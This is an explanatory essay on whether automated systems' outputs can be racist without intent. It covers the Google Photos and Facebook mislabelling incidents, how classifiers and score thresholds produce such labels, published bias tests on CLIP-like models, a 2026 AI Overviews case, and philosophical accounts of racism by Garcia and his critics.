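# Whether an automated system's output can be racist when nobody intended it

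## The Google Photos error and the question it raised

Philosophers, engineers and courts disagree about whether an automated system's output can be racist when nobody who built or ran the system intended it to be. The best-known case dates from June 2015, when Google Photos, a service that stores people's pictures and sorts them by what they show, put photographs of two Black people in a folder headed "Gorillas". Google apologised at once, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone at the company wanted the result. Some people nevertheless call it racist, while others call it only a bad error. Part of the disagreement is about how the software produced this result, but much of it is about what the word "racist" means and what sort of thing it can describe.

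### The incidents of 2015 and 2021

Google released Photos in May 2015. On the evening of Sunday 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in Brooklyn, was scrolling through his pictures and saw that the app had started to sort them by subject. It had recognised his brother's graduation. Then, as he recalled in WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), he found a series of pictures of himself and a friend at a concert labelled "gorilla". He posted a screenshot on Twitter with the words "My friend's not a gorilla." CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* lists other folders in the screenshot, of airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes and cars, all apparently labelled correctly.

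Accounts differ on the details. Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, gives the only count, more than 80 photographs, and says Alciné found pictures of his friend through a link she had sent. Most reports from 2015 describe pictures of the two of them together. Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* reproduces Alciné's posts from that night, which fit the 2015 version better because he wrote that the mislabelling was happening only with "photos I have with her". Metz suggests that he might have let a single bad label go. More than 80 bad labels are harder to attribute to one unusual picture, but the pictures came from one concert, so they were not independent trials.

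Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social network Google+, replied on Twitter within about two hours. He asked permission to examine the data in Alciné's account and called the result "100% Not OK". USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015) quotes a post in which he added that it was "high on my list of bugs you never want to see happen". After the first repair, Alciné reported that two photos still came up when he searched for the word, and Zunger explained that searches could still return pictures in which the software had failed to detect a face. WNYC reports that Google took 14 hours to reach a solution, but the company settled on removing the label altogether. Zunger promised better recognition of dark-skinned faces in the longer term and more caution about which words the app used for photos of people.

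Google spokeswoman Katie Watson said in the company's official statement that it was "appalled and genuinely sorry that this happened" and that automatic image labelling still needed a lot of work. She did not say whether the mistake was racist. Alciné was not satisfied. He had written, "I understand HOW this happens," and "the problem is moreso on the WHY." He wanted to know what sample images Google had collected to get such a result, and he told the BBC (*Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*) that he was waiting to see whether the company would really recruit more people of colour.

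Journalists immediately disagreed over whether to call the error racist. The AI Incident Database's *Images of Black People Labeled as Gorillas*, an entry in a public collection of reports on AI failures, gathers 23 articles on the case. The BBC's headline used "racist blunder" and the Guardian's "racist auto-tag", while the Wall Street Journal and the Canadian broadcaster CBC used "mistakenly". Rao (2015), in *ICYMI*, a short piece for the magazine Colorlines, suggested that either Google's programmers were playing a sick joke or they did not know that code could "manifest latent racism". Both explanations imply that the error was racist, while the headlines with "mistakenly" seem to imply that it was not.

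Facebook had a similar failure six years later. In September 2021, an automated prompt asked people who had watched a Daily Mail video whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". The video, which the British newspaper had posted to the site in June 2020, showed no primates other than humans. According to NPR's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021), it showed an encounter between a white man and a group of Black men celebrating a birthday, in which the white man appeared to call the police on them, and then cut to unrelated footage of officers arresting a Black tenant at his own home.

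Darci Groves, a former content design manager at Facebook, got a screenshot of the prompt from a friend, posted it on Twitter and took it to a feedback forum for current and former staff. The company apologised the next day. The New York Times' *Facebook Apologizes After A.I. Puts 'Primates' Label on Video of Black Men* (2021) quotes the company calling the prompt "an unacceptable error". It remained unclear how many other videos had drawn such prompts. A representative told the BBC, for *Facebook apology as AI labels black men 'primates'*, that it was "an algorithmic error" and that Facebook had switched off the entire topic-recommendation feature while it looked for the cause. Groves complained that the company could not keep making such mistakes and then apologising. Her objection to the repetition was fair, because the kind of failure Zunger could present as a nasty surprise in 2015 was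 well known in the industry by 2021.

### Classifiers, labels and ordinary mistakes

The "Gorillas" folder came from a classifier, a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a set of categories. Facebook's prompt very probably did too, though the company gave no cause in its first statements. People choose the categories. The program then processes many example pictures, learns which patterns of shape and colour go with which category, and sorts new pictures by those patterns. It attaches the category's name to each picture as a label, which it may show to the user. Nobody at the company looks at a particular photograph and decides to label it "gorilla".

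Many classifiers never show anyone a label. The software in a partly self-driving car has to detect and avoid obstacles, but no passenger needs to read how it classified them. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, contrast this with image tagging, the task that Google Photos performed, in which a program identifies what is important in a picture and people read the result. They also observe that the trouble in the 2015 error came from pairing the label "gorillas" with a photograph of two friends at a concert, either of which would have been harmless alone.

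Labeling errors were common at the time, and most were merely silly. The BBC mentions that Google Photos was tagging dogs as horses in May 2015. But some systems also labeled people as animals. USA Today reported that the photo-sharing site Flickr had just introduced a tagging system that identified both a Black man and a white woman as apes. Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, describes an iPhone that filed pictures of Black people under "Animal", and adds that a white colleague's children had once received the same label. So the same error can affect people of different races, but most observers react to it very differently when the person in the picture is Black. People disagree about whether this reflects a difference in the output itself or only in how it is received.

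### Intent, attitude, negligence and outcome

Someone who says "nobody meant it" could be denying any of several things. Racist intent is the aim of harming, excluding or degrading people because of their race. An estate agent has this intent if he steers Black buyers away from a street to keep it white. A racist attitude is a lasting state of mind, such as hatred, contempt or a belief that some group is inferior, and a person can have one without intending to do anything in particular. In *"I'm Not a Racist, But…"*, a study of how people use the word "racist", the philosopher Lawrence Blum (2002) imagines a white man who hates Black people but lives apart from them and hardly ever mentions his hatred.

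Negligence, a failure to take the care one owes to others, requires neither of these. One example is a school photographer who sets the lights for pale faces, never checks the prints, and sends Black families portraits in which they can barely make out their children's features. An outcome is how things turn out for people, however careful everyone was. Blum's example is a school lunch programme that relies heavily on milk, although many African Americans are lactose-intolerant. He thinks such a policy deserves moral concern even if it involved no bad motive and no failure of sensitivity.

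Unequal outcomes cannot be sufficient for racism, though. Peterson (2026), in *Racism*, a short survey of the philosophical theories, imagines a lottery that members of one race happen to win less often. If the cause is pure chance, the lottery is not racist, so an account of racism based on results must include a further condition.

The evidence on these four matters is very uneven in the Google case. The outcome is documented, but there is no evidence of intent. Outsiders know almost nothing about the engineers' attitudes, and the lack of a racist plan does not show that nobody had a racist attitude. The most specific testimony concerns negligence. Two former employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times for its 2023 article *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* that Google had trained the system on too few photos of Black people and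 had asked too few of its staff to try the feature before release. They said this eight years after the event, and the article does not name them. Even if they are right, companies are careless about many things, and it takes a further argument to show that carelessness that happened to hurt Black users was itself racist.

Two incidents that Blum discusses fit none of the four very well. In Boston, a white police officer hung a noose on a Black officer's motorcycle, as a joke and apparently without malice, and the official inquiry found no racism. The Black officer answered that nobody could do that near a Black man who knew his history and call it insignificant. In the other incident, a nine-year-old white boy shouted "Boy, pass the ball over here" to a Black teammate, and another child's father came close to calling him a racist. The nine-year-old surely had no racist aim, and it would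 be harsh to call him negligent. The word bothered the father because of what white Americans had long used it to do. Blum thinks the boy was almost certainly not a racist, and that people need a richer vocabulary ("racial insensitivity", "racial ignorance") for wrongs of this sort. The label in Alciné's app resembles these cases more than the milk. It took nothing from him that he could have counted, and it was offensive because of what the word has meant.

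### What the question is about

European social scientists first used the word "racism" in the 1930s, Blum writes, to condemn the Nazi doctrine that some races are superior to others. People now apply it far more widely. Peterson lists actions, policies, laws, institutions, language, beliefs, feelings and persons among the things people call racist. *Racism as Civic Vice*, a philosophical paper, adds jokes, crimes, symbols, interpretations of history and corporate policies. Blum complains that people overuse the word, yet he applies it to a school team's logo of a Native American in a headdress. He says the logo is racist because it demeans a group, even if nobody who displays it has racist beliefs. If he is right, some things without minds can be racist, so a classifier's lack of a mind does not settle whether its output can be racist.

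"Was it racist?" therefore has no single object, and in the Google case it could be about any of four.

- The program: a trained classifier neither hates nor despises anyone, so if it was racist, it was racist in the way that a rule or an object can be.
- The output: this is the pairing of that word with those faces, and it is what Alciné photographed and what most people have in mind.
- The company: here the evidence would be Google's own choices about which images to collect, how much to test and whom to hire. USA Today gave the share of African Americans among its employees as 2 per cent, and quoted the journalist Charles Pulliam-Moore's suggestion that such errors would be rarer if the industry hired more engineers of colour.
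- The surrounding practice: this takes in the habits of the whole industry, and of the society that supplied its pictures and its words.

The answers can differ, since someone might think the output was racist but nobody at Google was, or that the output was a fluke but the industry's hiring is disgraceful. Peterson's main example of a racist practice, redlining, shows how this can happen. American lenders refused credit by postal district, and because of segregation a person's district often revealed their race. People call redlining racist even though many of the bankers may have done only what their bosses or their industry expected, without hating anyone or believing anyone inferior.

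### Discrimination and representational harm

Racial discrimination is a narrower idea than racism. It means treating people worse because of their race, and the standard cases are refusals of a job, a loan or a home. Google didn't refuse Alciné anything, so anyone who wants to call the incident discrimination will probably have to say that the service worked less well for Black users than for others. The AI Incident Database has an entry to that effect, in which an automated system classified the case first under "unequal performance across groups" and second under "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation".

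Researchers who study software fairness also call what happened a representational harm, a harm done through the way a system portrays a group. Katzman and colleagues distinguish this from allocational harm, which is denying people a good such as a job or loan. They describe four ways image tagging can cause representational harm: by treating the boundaries between social groups as natural and fixed, by stereotyping a group, by demeaning it, or by erasing it. The gorilla label is their example of demeaning, which they define as suggesting that members of one group are less worthy of respect than members of others. They also hold that such harms affect the standing of the whole group. If so, the folder harmed even Black people who never heard of it, but that claim is much harder to check than one about a refused loan.

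Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, object that writers on AI use "harm" sometimes for what a system does and sometimes for the effects. Under their proposal, which they designed for programs that generate language, demeaning is something a system does, and a representational harm occurs when an output has the effect of entrenching a harmful social hierarchy. Applied to Google Photos, this would make the folder demeaning as soon as it appeared, but leave open how much it entrenched such a hierarchy. Such uncertainty may be partly because representational harms got less attention than unfair access to resources. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) notes that researchers concentrated on systems that shaped access to jobs, housing or credit because, until recently, most high-stakes systems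 were of that kind. It also notes that image tagging was one of the areas in which harms of portrayal first became visible.

None of these three ideas implies the others. A program that tags female doctors as nurses does representational harm but isn't racist. Blum's solitary hater is racist but doesn't discriminate against or portray anyone. One can therefore agree with Katzman and colleagues that the label did representational harm and still doubt that it was racist.

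Philosophers have responded to that doubt with three main kinds of answer. On an attitude account, racism is fundamentally a fault in someone's will, feelings, beliefs or biases, and the label was racist only if it came from such a fault. On a structural account, racism is fundamentally a system of social relations that keeps a racial group at a disadvantage, and software can belong to that system whatever its makers think or feel. On an expressive account, an act or output is wrong because of what it conveys about a group, and it can convey this even if its author didn't mean to.

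## How a classifier can produce the label without anyone intending it

Alciné wrote in 2015 that he understood how the mistake happened. A classifier learns from examples, then gives each category a score before showing a label. "Gorilla" can score high without anyone writing a rule about race. This can happen for more than one reason, and the reasons differ in how closely they connect the label to anyone's racism.

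### From examples to scores

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias*, explains the process with a simple classifier called nearest-neighbour. Suppose a program has to tell skis from snowboards. An engineer gives it the length and width of many objects, each correctly labelled, and the program stores them as points on a chart. When a new object arrives, the program finds the five closest points and gives the object the label most of them have. If four are snowboards and one is a ski, it labels the object a snowboard.

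Johnson describes an engineer who writes a program to sort people by age into those who are good and those who are bad with computers. Most of the older people in her examples are labelled "bad with computers". A new person of 75 is closest in age to them, so the program gives that person the same label. The program behaves as if it contained the stereotype that old people are bad with computers. But nobody wrote the stereotype into the code, and nobody could find it there, because the program contains only labelled points and a formula for distance. Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit".

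She describes three ways the examples might have become skewed. The engineer may have collected them badly, for instance at a library on a day when teenagers were teaching residents of an assisted living home to use social media. The person who labelled them may have been prejudiced and marked competent old people as incompetent. Or the sample may be accurate, and the skew may reflect real differences produced by past discrimination. Only the prejudiced labelling involves a fault in anyone's attitude, and the labeller need not have worked on the software.

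The same thing can happen with photographs. A program might have thousands of pictures of gorillas, thousands of pale-skinned people and only a handful of dark-skinned people. In colour and contrast, a picture of a Black woman in dim light might be closer to three of the gorilla pictures than to any of the pale faces. If those three are among the five closest pictures, they form a majority, and the program labels her a gorilla. Real image classifiers are much more complicated. They use many measurements derived from the pixels, and engineers often can't say what a particular measurement stands for. Johnson thinks explicit stereotype rules are even less likely in such systems, although the systems still produce biased results.

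Removing race from the program does not solve the problem. Johnson points out that a lender's program can use postal districts as a stand-in for race, much as lenders did in redlining. A photo classifier with no category called "Black person" can still handle Black people's pictures differently, based on the pixels alone.

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, shows how learning from examples works on a large scale, and most of the published tests discussed below used it or something similar. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet, each with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step takes a batch of N pictures and their N captions. Of the N × N possible picture-caption pairs, only N are real. The training procedure adjusts CLIP's internal numbers so that the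 real pairs become more similar and the other N² − N pairs less similar. With batches of 32,768, that means over a billion comparisons at each step. Nobody has to list the categories in advance. After training, a user can type in any category names, and CLIP scores each one by how similar its text is to the picture.

### From scores to a displayed label

Software usually converts these scores into shares that add up to 1, then shows the name with the highest share. If a photo of a person gets 0.52 for "gorilla" and 0.48 for "person", the user sees "gorilla", even though the two are nearly tied. In the standard formula, each share is proportional to *e* raised to the power of the raw score, so a difference of about 0.08 in the raw scores is enough to produce this result. CLIP's software multiplies similarities by about 100 before this step, so a difference of 0.0008 on a scale from −1 to 1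 would be enough.

The usual rule makes sense if all mistakes are equally bad, but these two are not. Suppose that wrongly calling a person a gorilla is 1,000 times worse than failing to label a real gorilla, and let *p* be the probability that the picture shows a gorilla. If the app shows the label, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is 1,000 × (1 − *p*). If it withholds the label, the expected cost is just *p*. Showing the label is therefore better only when

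1,000 × (1 − *p*) < *p*, or *p* > 1000/1001, which is about 0.999.

Suppose showing a wrong label does 1,000 units of harm and withholding a correct one does 1. If the label has a 0.52 probability of being correct, showing it has an expected harm of 480 and withholding it has an expected harm of 0.52. Even if showing a wrong label were only ten times as harmful as withholding a correct one, the system should show the label only when the probability is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

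Accuracy, the usual measure of error, is the share of pictures that a program labels correctly, and it gives every mistake the same weight. In a test of 10,000 pictures, a program that labels ten Black people as gorillas and makes no other errors has an accuracy of 99.9 per cent, and so does one that labels ten dogs as horses. An engineer who chooses between the two by accuracy alone has in effect decided that the mistakes are equally bad, perhaps without considering the question.

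The figure of 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows how to measure the harm of an insult properly. The calculation also assumes that a score of 0.52 means a 52 per cent chance, but many classifiers give scores that are higher than their accuracy justifies. A high threshold doesn't protect against a program that gives the wrong answer a score of 0.9995. Google removed the label, which is equivalent to setting the threshold too high for any score to reach, but this means people can't find their pictures of real gorillas. *Book Review*, which discusses Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, quotes a Wired report that the label was still switched off in 2018.

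Thresholds can also prevent users from seeing what a model has learned. In *Evaluating CLIP*, a study from OpenAI, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had the model label photos of members of the US Congress. When they kept only labels with a score of at least 4 per cent, the top ones for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered the threshold to 0.5 per cent, the same model's labels began to include "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

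### Two causal routes

There are two main explanations of how "gorilla" could score highest for a Black person's photo. One is that the program is bad at telling dark-skinned faces apart from other things. The developers may have trained it on too few examples of such faces, or tested it on too few Black people to notice the problem. Cameras can contribute too, because a camera that sets its exposure for pale skin or a bright stage records less detail in a dark face. On this explanation, "gorilla" scores high because gorillas are dark and have faces, and it would do so even if nobody had ever used the comparison as an insult.

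The other explanation is learned association, in which the program picks up the comparison from what people write. Racists have long likened Black people to apes, and some of them do it online, under photographs. If engineers train a program to match pictures with the words around them, and enough of those words are insults, the program will learn to associate Black faces more closely with the word "gorilla". The people who wrote the insults had racist intent, but the engineers need not share it or know about it.

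For Google Photos, the evidence suggests that Black people were poorly represented in the training pictures. The two former employees blamed those pictures and too little testing, and Zunger's remarks about undetected faces and dark skin fit with this. This type of failure was already known. Johnson cites a 2012 study by Klare and colleagues that found face-recognition software consistently less accurate on women, African Americans and younger people. *Book Review*, like many retellings, states as fact that a shortage of Black people in the data caused the error, but two anonymous recollections can't support that much certainty. Google has not released the training pictures, and there is no public figure for how often the classifier made this mistake with Black people or anyone else.

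Learned association is a reasonable conjecture in the Google case, but nobody has pointed to a racist caption in Google's training data or shown that the system learned from captions at all.

A purely visual error would tend to label a person "gorilla" more often than "seal", because gorillas look more like people. The choice of word therefore doesn't by itself show that the racist insult influenced the label. In 2015, Flickr's system tagged a white woman as an ape, which suggests that such labels can arise without that influence.

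If poor representation causes the problem, better photographs and more examples of dark-skinned people should reduce it. But if the cause is a learned association, the problem could persist even in well-lit studio portraits, and might get worse as developers add more text from the web.

Too few training examples and a learned association could both contribute to the label. Epstein, Chen and colleagues (2024) conjecture as much about image generators in *T-HITL Effectively Addresses Problematic Associations in Image Generation*, a study from Meta. A program with few examples of a woman standing next to an elephant may blend the two into one figure. But if it already links a group of people with something negative, it may still produce that link after it has learned to keep two things apart. They cite the likening of Black people to apes as a long-standing example. Their experiments dealt with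 women and hippopotamuses, disabled people and vegetables, and people and sheep, so they don't show which cause matters more for apes.

### Tests on CLIP and similar models

Since 2021 researchers have tested several image models for this kind of error, but the tests don't cleanly separate the two explanations. Agarwal and colleagues ran CLIP on 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of face photos sorted by race, gender and age. The model had to choose one label for each face. Fourteen labels combined a race with a gender, and the researchers added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). The table shows the percentage of faces in each group that got a non-human or crime-related label.

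| FairFace category | Non-human label (%) | Crime label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Indian | 7.6 | 24.4 |
| White | 5.5 | 24.9 |
| Latino | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0 | 19.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| East Asian | 0.0 | 1.3 |

The non-human column resembles the Google error, and either explanation could account for it. CLIP learned from web captions, so it could have picked up the insult, but its training pictures could also have included too few Black faces. Learned association explains the crime column less well. In the United States the stereotype of the criminal attaches to Black people, yet CLIP used crime labels more often for White and Indian faces. A face labelled non-human could not also get a crime label, but that does not fully explain the difference. Among the remaining faces, CLIP still gave crime labels to about 19 per cent of Black faces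 and 26 per cent of White ones. So CLIP did not simply reproduce every racist idea on the internet, and it would be rash to assume that it got the ape labels that way.

Age made a large difference as well. People under 20 were the most likely to get both kinds of label, so the researchers added "child" to the list and ran the same model again. Among those aged 10 to 19, the share with a crime or non-human label fell from 29.5 to 14.7 per cent. Among people over 70, it fell only from 10.4 to 9.4 per cent. CLIP had to choose a label from the list, and the first list had no good one for many young faces, so the first result doesn't show that web captions are full of hatred for teenagers. Whoever writes the list can therefore cause or prevent a good part of the offence without changing the model.

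*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared two public collections of captioned pictures from the web, LAION-400M, with 400 million pairs, and LAION-2B-en, with about 2.3 billion. An automatic detector rated 0.298 per cent of sampled captions from the smaller collection as hateful, and 0.344 per cent from the larger one. The researchers then tested two models of the same design and size, one trained on each collection, on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. Everyone in the portraits wears the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression, against a white background and in the same light. The models could label each portrait "human being" or one of the seven offensive labels from OpenAI's test.

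The model trained on more data did worse. It labelled 9.4 per cent of the portraits "human being", compared with 18.6 per cent for the other model. It labelled 77.4 per cent of the Black men and 41.3 per cent of the Black women "criminal", compared with 14 and 21.2 per cent for the other model.

Bad lighting cannot explain these results, and more text from the web seems to have made them worse, as we would expect if the classifier had learned the association. But the labels that increased most were "criminal" and "suspicious person", not the ape labels. The rise in hateful captions, roughly five in every 10,000, also seems too small to have multiplied a rate by five on its own. The two collections also differed in other ways. For the larger one, the compilers had relaxed the filter that removes pictures whose captions do not match them.

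The list of labels also matters. OpenAI's original CLIP gave a crime or non-human label to about a fifth of the FairFace pictures, but to nearly 87 per cent of the portraits in Birhane and colleagues' test. The two tests used different photographs and different alternative labels. Birhane and colleagues used "human being", which few people would write as a caption for a portrait. The very high absolute rates probably reflect that choice more than what a user would encounter in an ordinary app. The differences between the two LAION models are more informative, because both were tested with the same list.

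The clearest evidence on skin tone comes from *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, who worked at Meta, tested models on videos of 5,567 participants from seven countries. The models chose labels from 1,000 standard object categories plus "people" and "face". The researchers counted a result as harmful if most of a model's top five labels came from a list of 18 apes and monkeys, "pig" and "cockroach". On average, this happened for 72.9 per cent of people with the darkest skin and 21.6 per cent of those with the lightest. For BLIP-2, a newer model than CLIP, the figures were 44.5 and 6.7 per cent. Primates were the most common harmful labels.

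The absolute rates are again inflated, because only two of the thousand or so labels plainly describe a person, so at least three of the top five had to be something else. That doesn't explain the gap between skin tones, since the models chose from the same labels for everyone. Unlucky frames also seem an unlikely explanation, because 245 people got harmful labels in every one of their videos. Face masks sharply reduced the problem in all the models, which suggests that the shape of the mouth and nose contributed as well as skin colour. The differences by gender were less consistent. One version of CLIP gave harmful labels to 57.5 per cent of women and 27.5 per cent of men, while BLIP-2 gave them to more men than women. If the models had simply learned a single popular insult, their results probably wouldn't differ so much, but nobody has tested this properly.

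Both studies also support the point about ordinary error measures. The model that labelled three-quarters of the Black men criminals scored slightly better than its smaller-data counterpart on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition (75.4 against 73.9 per cent). BLIP-2 beats CLIP on the usual benchmarks, yet the ratio between its rates for dark and light skin was about twice as bad as CLIP's. Hazirbas and colleagues also found that larger versions of CLIP were more confident in their harmful labels, which makes such errors harder to catch with a confidence threshold.

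All of these models are old, so their error rates should not be read as estimates for current products. The most prominent recent case, from August 2026, involved text instead of photographs.

### The AI Overviews case

Text is a useful comparison because it involves no cameras, lighting or skin. If a program that handles only words treats groups differently, it must have learned the difference from words. Johnson describes a 2017 study by Caliskan and colleagues in which a program learned from 840 billion words of web text and then associated typical African-American names more with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones. Birhane and colleagues mention a test of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in which 66 out of 100 continuations of prompts containing the word "Muslim" were violent, far more than for other religions.

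In August 2026 something similar appeared in AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of Google's search page. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist “Advice” About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, followed up a Reddit complaint by searching for "I'm alone with an African". The summary's advice, if they felt unsafe, was to lock the door, move to a safe place and call the emergency services. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, collected further examples. A search about a Briton produced a suggestion to make a cup of tea, and one about an Italian mentioned "charm" and lively conversation. A search about an Algerian produced police numbers and a question about whether the user was in danger.

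Google replied on 20 August that the results were "not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It has also said that the answers vary with the exact wording of a search and aren't specific to any one group.

That defence has some merit. The words "I'm alone with" sound a little like the start of a call for help, so a cautious system might offer an emergency number to anyone who typed them. Not every answer fitted the pattern, either. A search about a Haitian produced the reply that nationality makes no difference. In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, Mitra (2026), an information retrieval researcher, describes getting a hostile answer for "muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu", and notes that other people reported hostile answers for other religions. Mitra thinks the results almost certainly depend on the place, time and user,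 and perhaps also on random sampling by the software. Screenshots from different people are therefore a poor basis for comparing groups.

The French technology site Next ran something closer to a controlled test. As Hajdari reports, it gave three chatbots, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, the same kind of statement about a range of nationalities. All three gave more favourable answers about Western nationalities and less favourable ones about several African nationalities, though to different degrees. All three also presented Romani people as dangerous, though ChatGPT and Claude did so only after Next rephrased the statement as a question. A general tendency to be cautious would not produce these differences between nationalities. The three companies train their models separately, so the most likely common cause is the web text they all use.

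Google's search summaries could also pick up a stereotype from a web page retrieved during the search, even if the model hadn't learned it in training. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* describes a case in which Google attributed an answer about race to a particular site. Outsiders can't easily tell which source was responsible in August, and by the 26th the same searches no longer gave the same answers.

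## The argument that racism requires a racist mind

People who think the "Gorillas" folder was only a bad error can defend that view with a short argument:

1. Racism is at bottom a fault in somebody's mind.
2. A classifier has no mind of the kind that could have this fault.
3. The people who made the classifier did not have it either.
4. So nothing about the folder was racist.

The argument has a gap, because people other than the app's makers could have shaped the label, such as those who wrote insults under photographs on the web. The third premise is also very likely false if it means that nobody who worked on the app had any racist attitude. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 50 has such an attitude and that 100 people worked on the app. If their attitudes are independent, the chance that at least one of them has it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. But an engineer who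 despises Black people and works only on the billing page has done nothing to produce the folder. The argument therefore needs the causal premise that nobody's racist attitude shaped the label, and the absence of a racist plan isn't enough to establish that.

### Racism as ill will or disregard

Jorge Garcia, a philosopher at Boston College, has defended the first premise since the 1990s. His article "The Heart of Racism" (1996), quoted in *Racism in the Heart* (2014), a philosophy course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, defines racism as "a form of morally insufficient (i.e., vicious) concern or respect for some others". The racist has too little concern or respect for these people because of the race he assigns them to. Garcia thinks this fault lies in the will and the feelings, and that a person can have it without ever acting on it. Someone who does act on it may try to injure people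 because of their race, or he may be careless about injuring them because people of that race don't matter much to him.

A person can fail to take care without aiming at anything, so racism in this sense is wider than racist intent. *Wrongful Racial Discrimination in Moral Analysis* (Garcia, 2018) describes five attitudes that an anti-Black racist might have. He may want Black people to do badly, or he may be indifferent to how they do. He may wish them well too weakly for it to count for much, wish them well but never act on it, or look after them condescendingly, as an adult might treat a child. Someone with any of the last four attitudes could truthfully say that he never meant any harm.

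Garcia discusses a city that raises its subway fare, which hurts Black residents most because more of them are poor and depend on the subway. The legal scholar Charles Lawrence had asked whether this unequal effect might make the increase institutional racism. Garcia replies that the effect alone does not establish that. But Garcia holds that it is racist of voters or officials to keep the higher fare if they know about the harm and refuse to redress it out of a racist lack of concern, even if all they wanted was the money.

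A similar test applies to software. Suppose a manager knows that her team has hardly tried the app on dark-skinned faces and releases it anyway. If she would have waited had white customers been at risk of a comparable insult, she gives Black customers less weight, and on Garcia's account this is racism. If she would have released it regardless, she is careless with everybody. The two former Google employees who spoke of too few pictures and too little testing could have been describing either case.

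Garcia does think that someone shows a lack of concern if she goes ahead with an action she could easily expect to harm an oppressed group. He writes that "in a racist" we can assume this lack of concern is partly about race. That assumption applies only to people we already have reason to call racists. He also counts a result as an accident if the agent neither intended nor foresaw it. The 2015 label was probably an accident by that standard. Facebook's 2021 prompt is harder to excuse as an accident, since people in the industry knew about the earlier case.

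### How institutions and objects become racist

Garcia holds that only people, alone or acting together, can discriminate. Rules, customs and systems do so in a derivative sense, through the people who create, follow or maintain them. He "cheerfully" accepts that there is no such thing as indirect racial discrimination, meaning discrimination that consists only in a policy's unequal effects. One of his reasons is that effects depend on luck. An outrageous racist attack might provoke a backlash so strong that the attack weakens racial disadvantage in the long run more than it supports it, and he doesn't think this should affect whether the attack was objectionable.

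Garcia's derivative sense covers many cases, however. Racism can "infect" an institution when people design it, set it up, first put its policies into practice or carry them out later. It can also do so when people maintain the institution, which includes not bothering, for racist reasons, to repair it. The 1996 article adds two cases. In the first, officials continue to carry out, without understanding it, a policy that racists designed to disadvantage a group. Garcia is willing to call this institutional racism even if the policy no longer harms anyone. In the second, a person with no ill will acts on behalf of people who have it, like a shop assistant who follows Black customers because the owner told him to. Garcia says such an action is racist in an extended sense, and that the agent may be less to blame.

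This gives different results for the two ways a classifier can come to produce the label. If the cause was a shortage of dark-skinned faces in the training pictures, any derivative racism has to come from the people who chose the pictures and planned the tests, or from those who later left the system unchanged. We would have to know their reasons. Perhaps they used whatever pictures were easiest to get and would have been just as lazy about any other group.

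If the program learned the comparison from racist captions, there is no need to speculate about the engineers' attitudes. Other people supplied the ill will, and the engineers passed on the result, as the uncomprehending officials did. The parallel isn't perfect, because racists designed the officials' policy for that office to carry out, while the people who posted insults online weren't making anything for Google and presumably never imagined that a photo app might learn from them. Still, a photocopy of a racist leaflet is racist even though a machine produced it and the person using the machine may not have read the leaflet.

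In *A Volitional Account of Racist Beliefs, Contamination, and Objects* (2018), Garcia also explains how both physical and abstract objects can be "characteristically" racist. In his paper on discrimination, he calls a belief racist when holding it is characteristic of racists. Likening Black people to gorillas is surely characteristic of racists, so if the same idea extends to labels, Garcia might have to call the label racist no matter how it arose. But according to the MIT handout, he also holds that racially offensive speech isn't racist unless racial hatred motivates it. Perhaps these claims can be reconciled by distinguishing a kind of remark from a particular use of it. The label would then be the sort of thing racists say, even though no racist produced it in this case. That seems a fair description of the folder, but it only partly supports each side.

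### Mills's and Shelby's objections

Mills (2003), in *"Heart" Attack*, argues that racism doesn't require ill will, and that Garcia tacitly relies on beliefs while claiming to do without them. He also thinks that Garcia revises the everyday meaning of "racism", and that left-wing analyses of social structure explain racism better. The obvious counterexample to the claim that racism requires ill will is the benevolent racist, such as a colonial official who believes that Africans are childlike and devotes his life to their welfare. Garcia replies that holding people to be inferior already involves disregard for them, and that the official's kindness is an abusive paternalism, which is why he includes condescension in his list of racist attitudes.

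*Putting Racism Back in the Head* (Scott, 2025) gives an example that is harder to answer. A boxing coach believes that Black men are disposed to violence. He finds this admirable, and he treats the Black teenagers who come to his gym with particular warmth and respect. He wishes them well and doesn't look down on them, yet he seems to be a racist. Garcia could say that the coach respects a caricature and not the boys. But this reply concedes a good deal, because a caricature is wrong in being false, and falsity is a fault in a belief.

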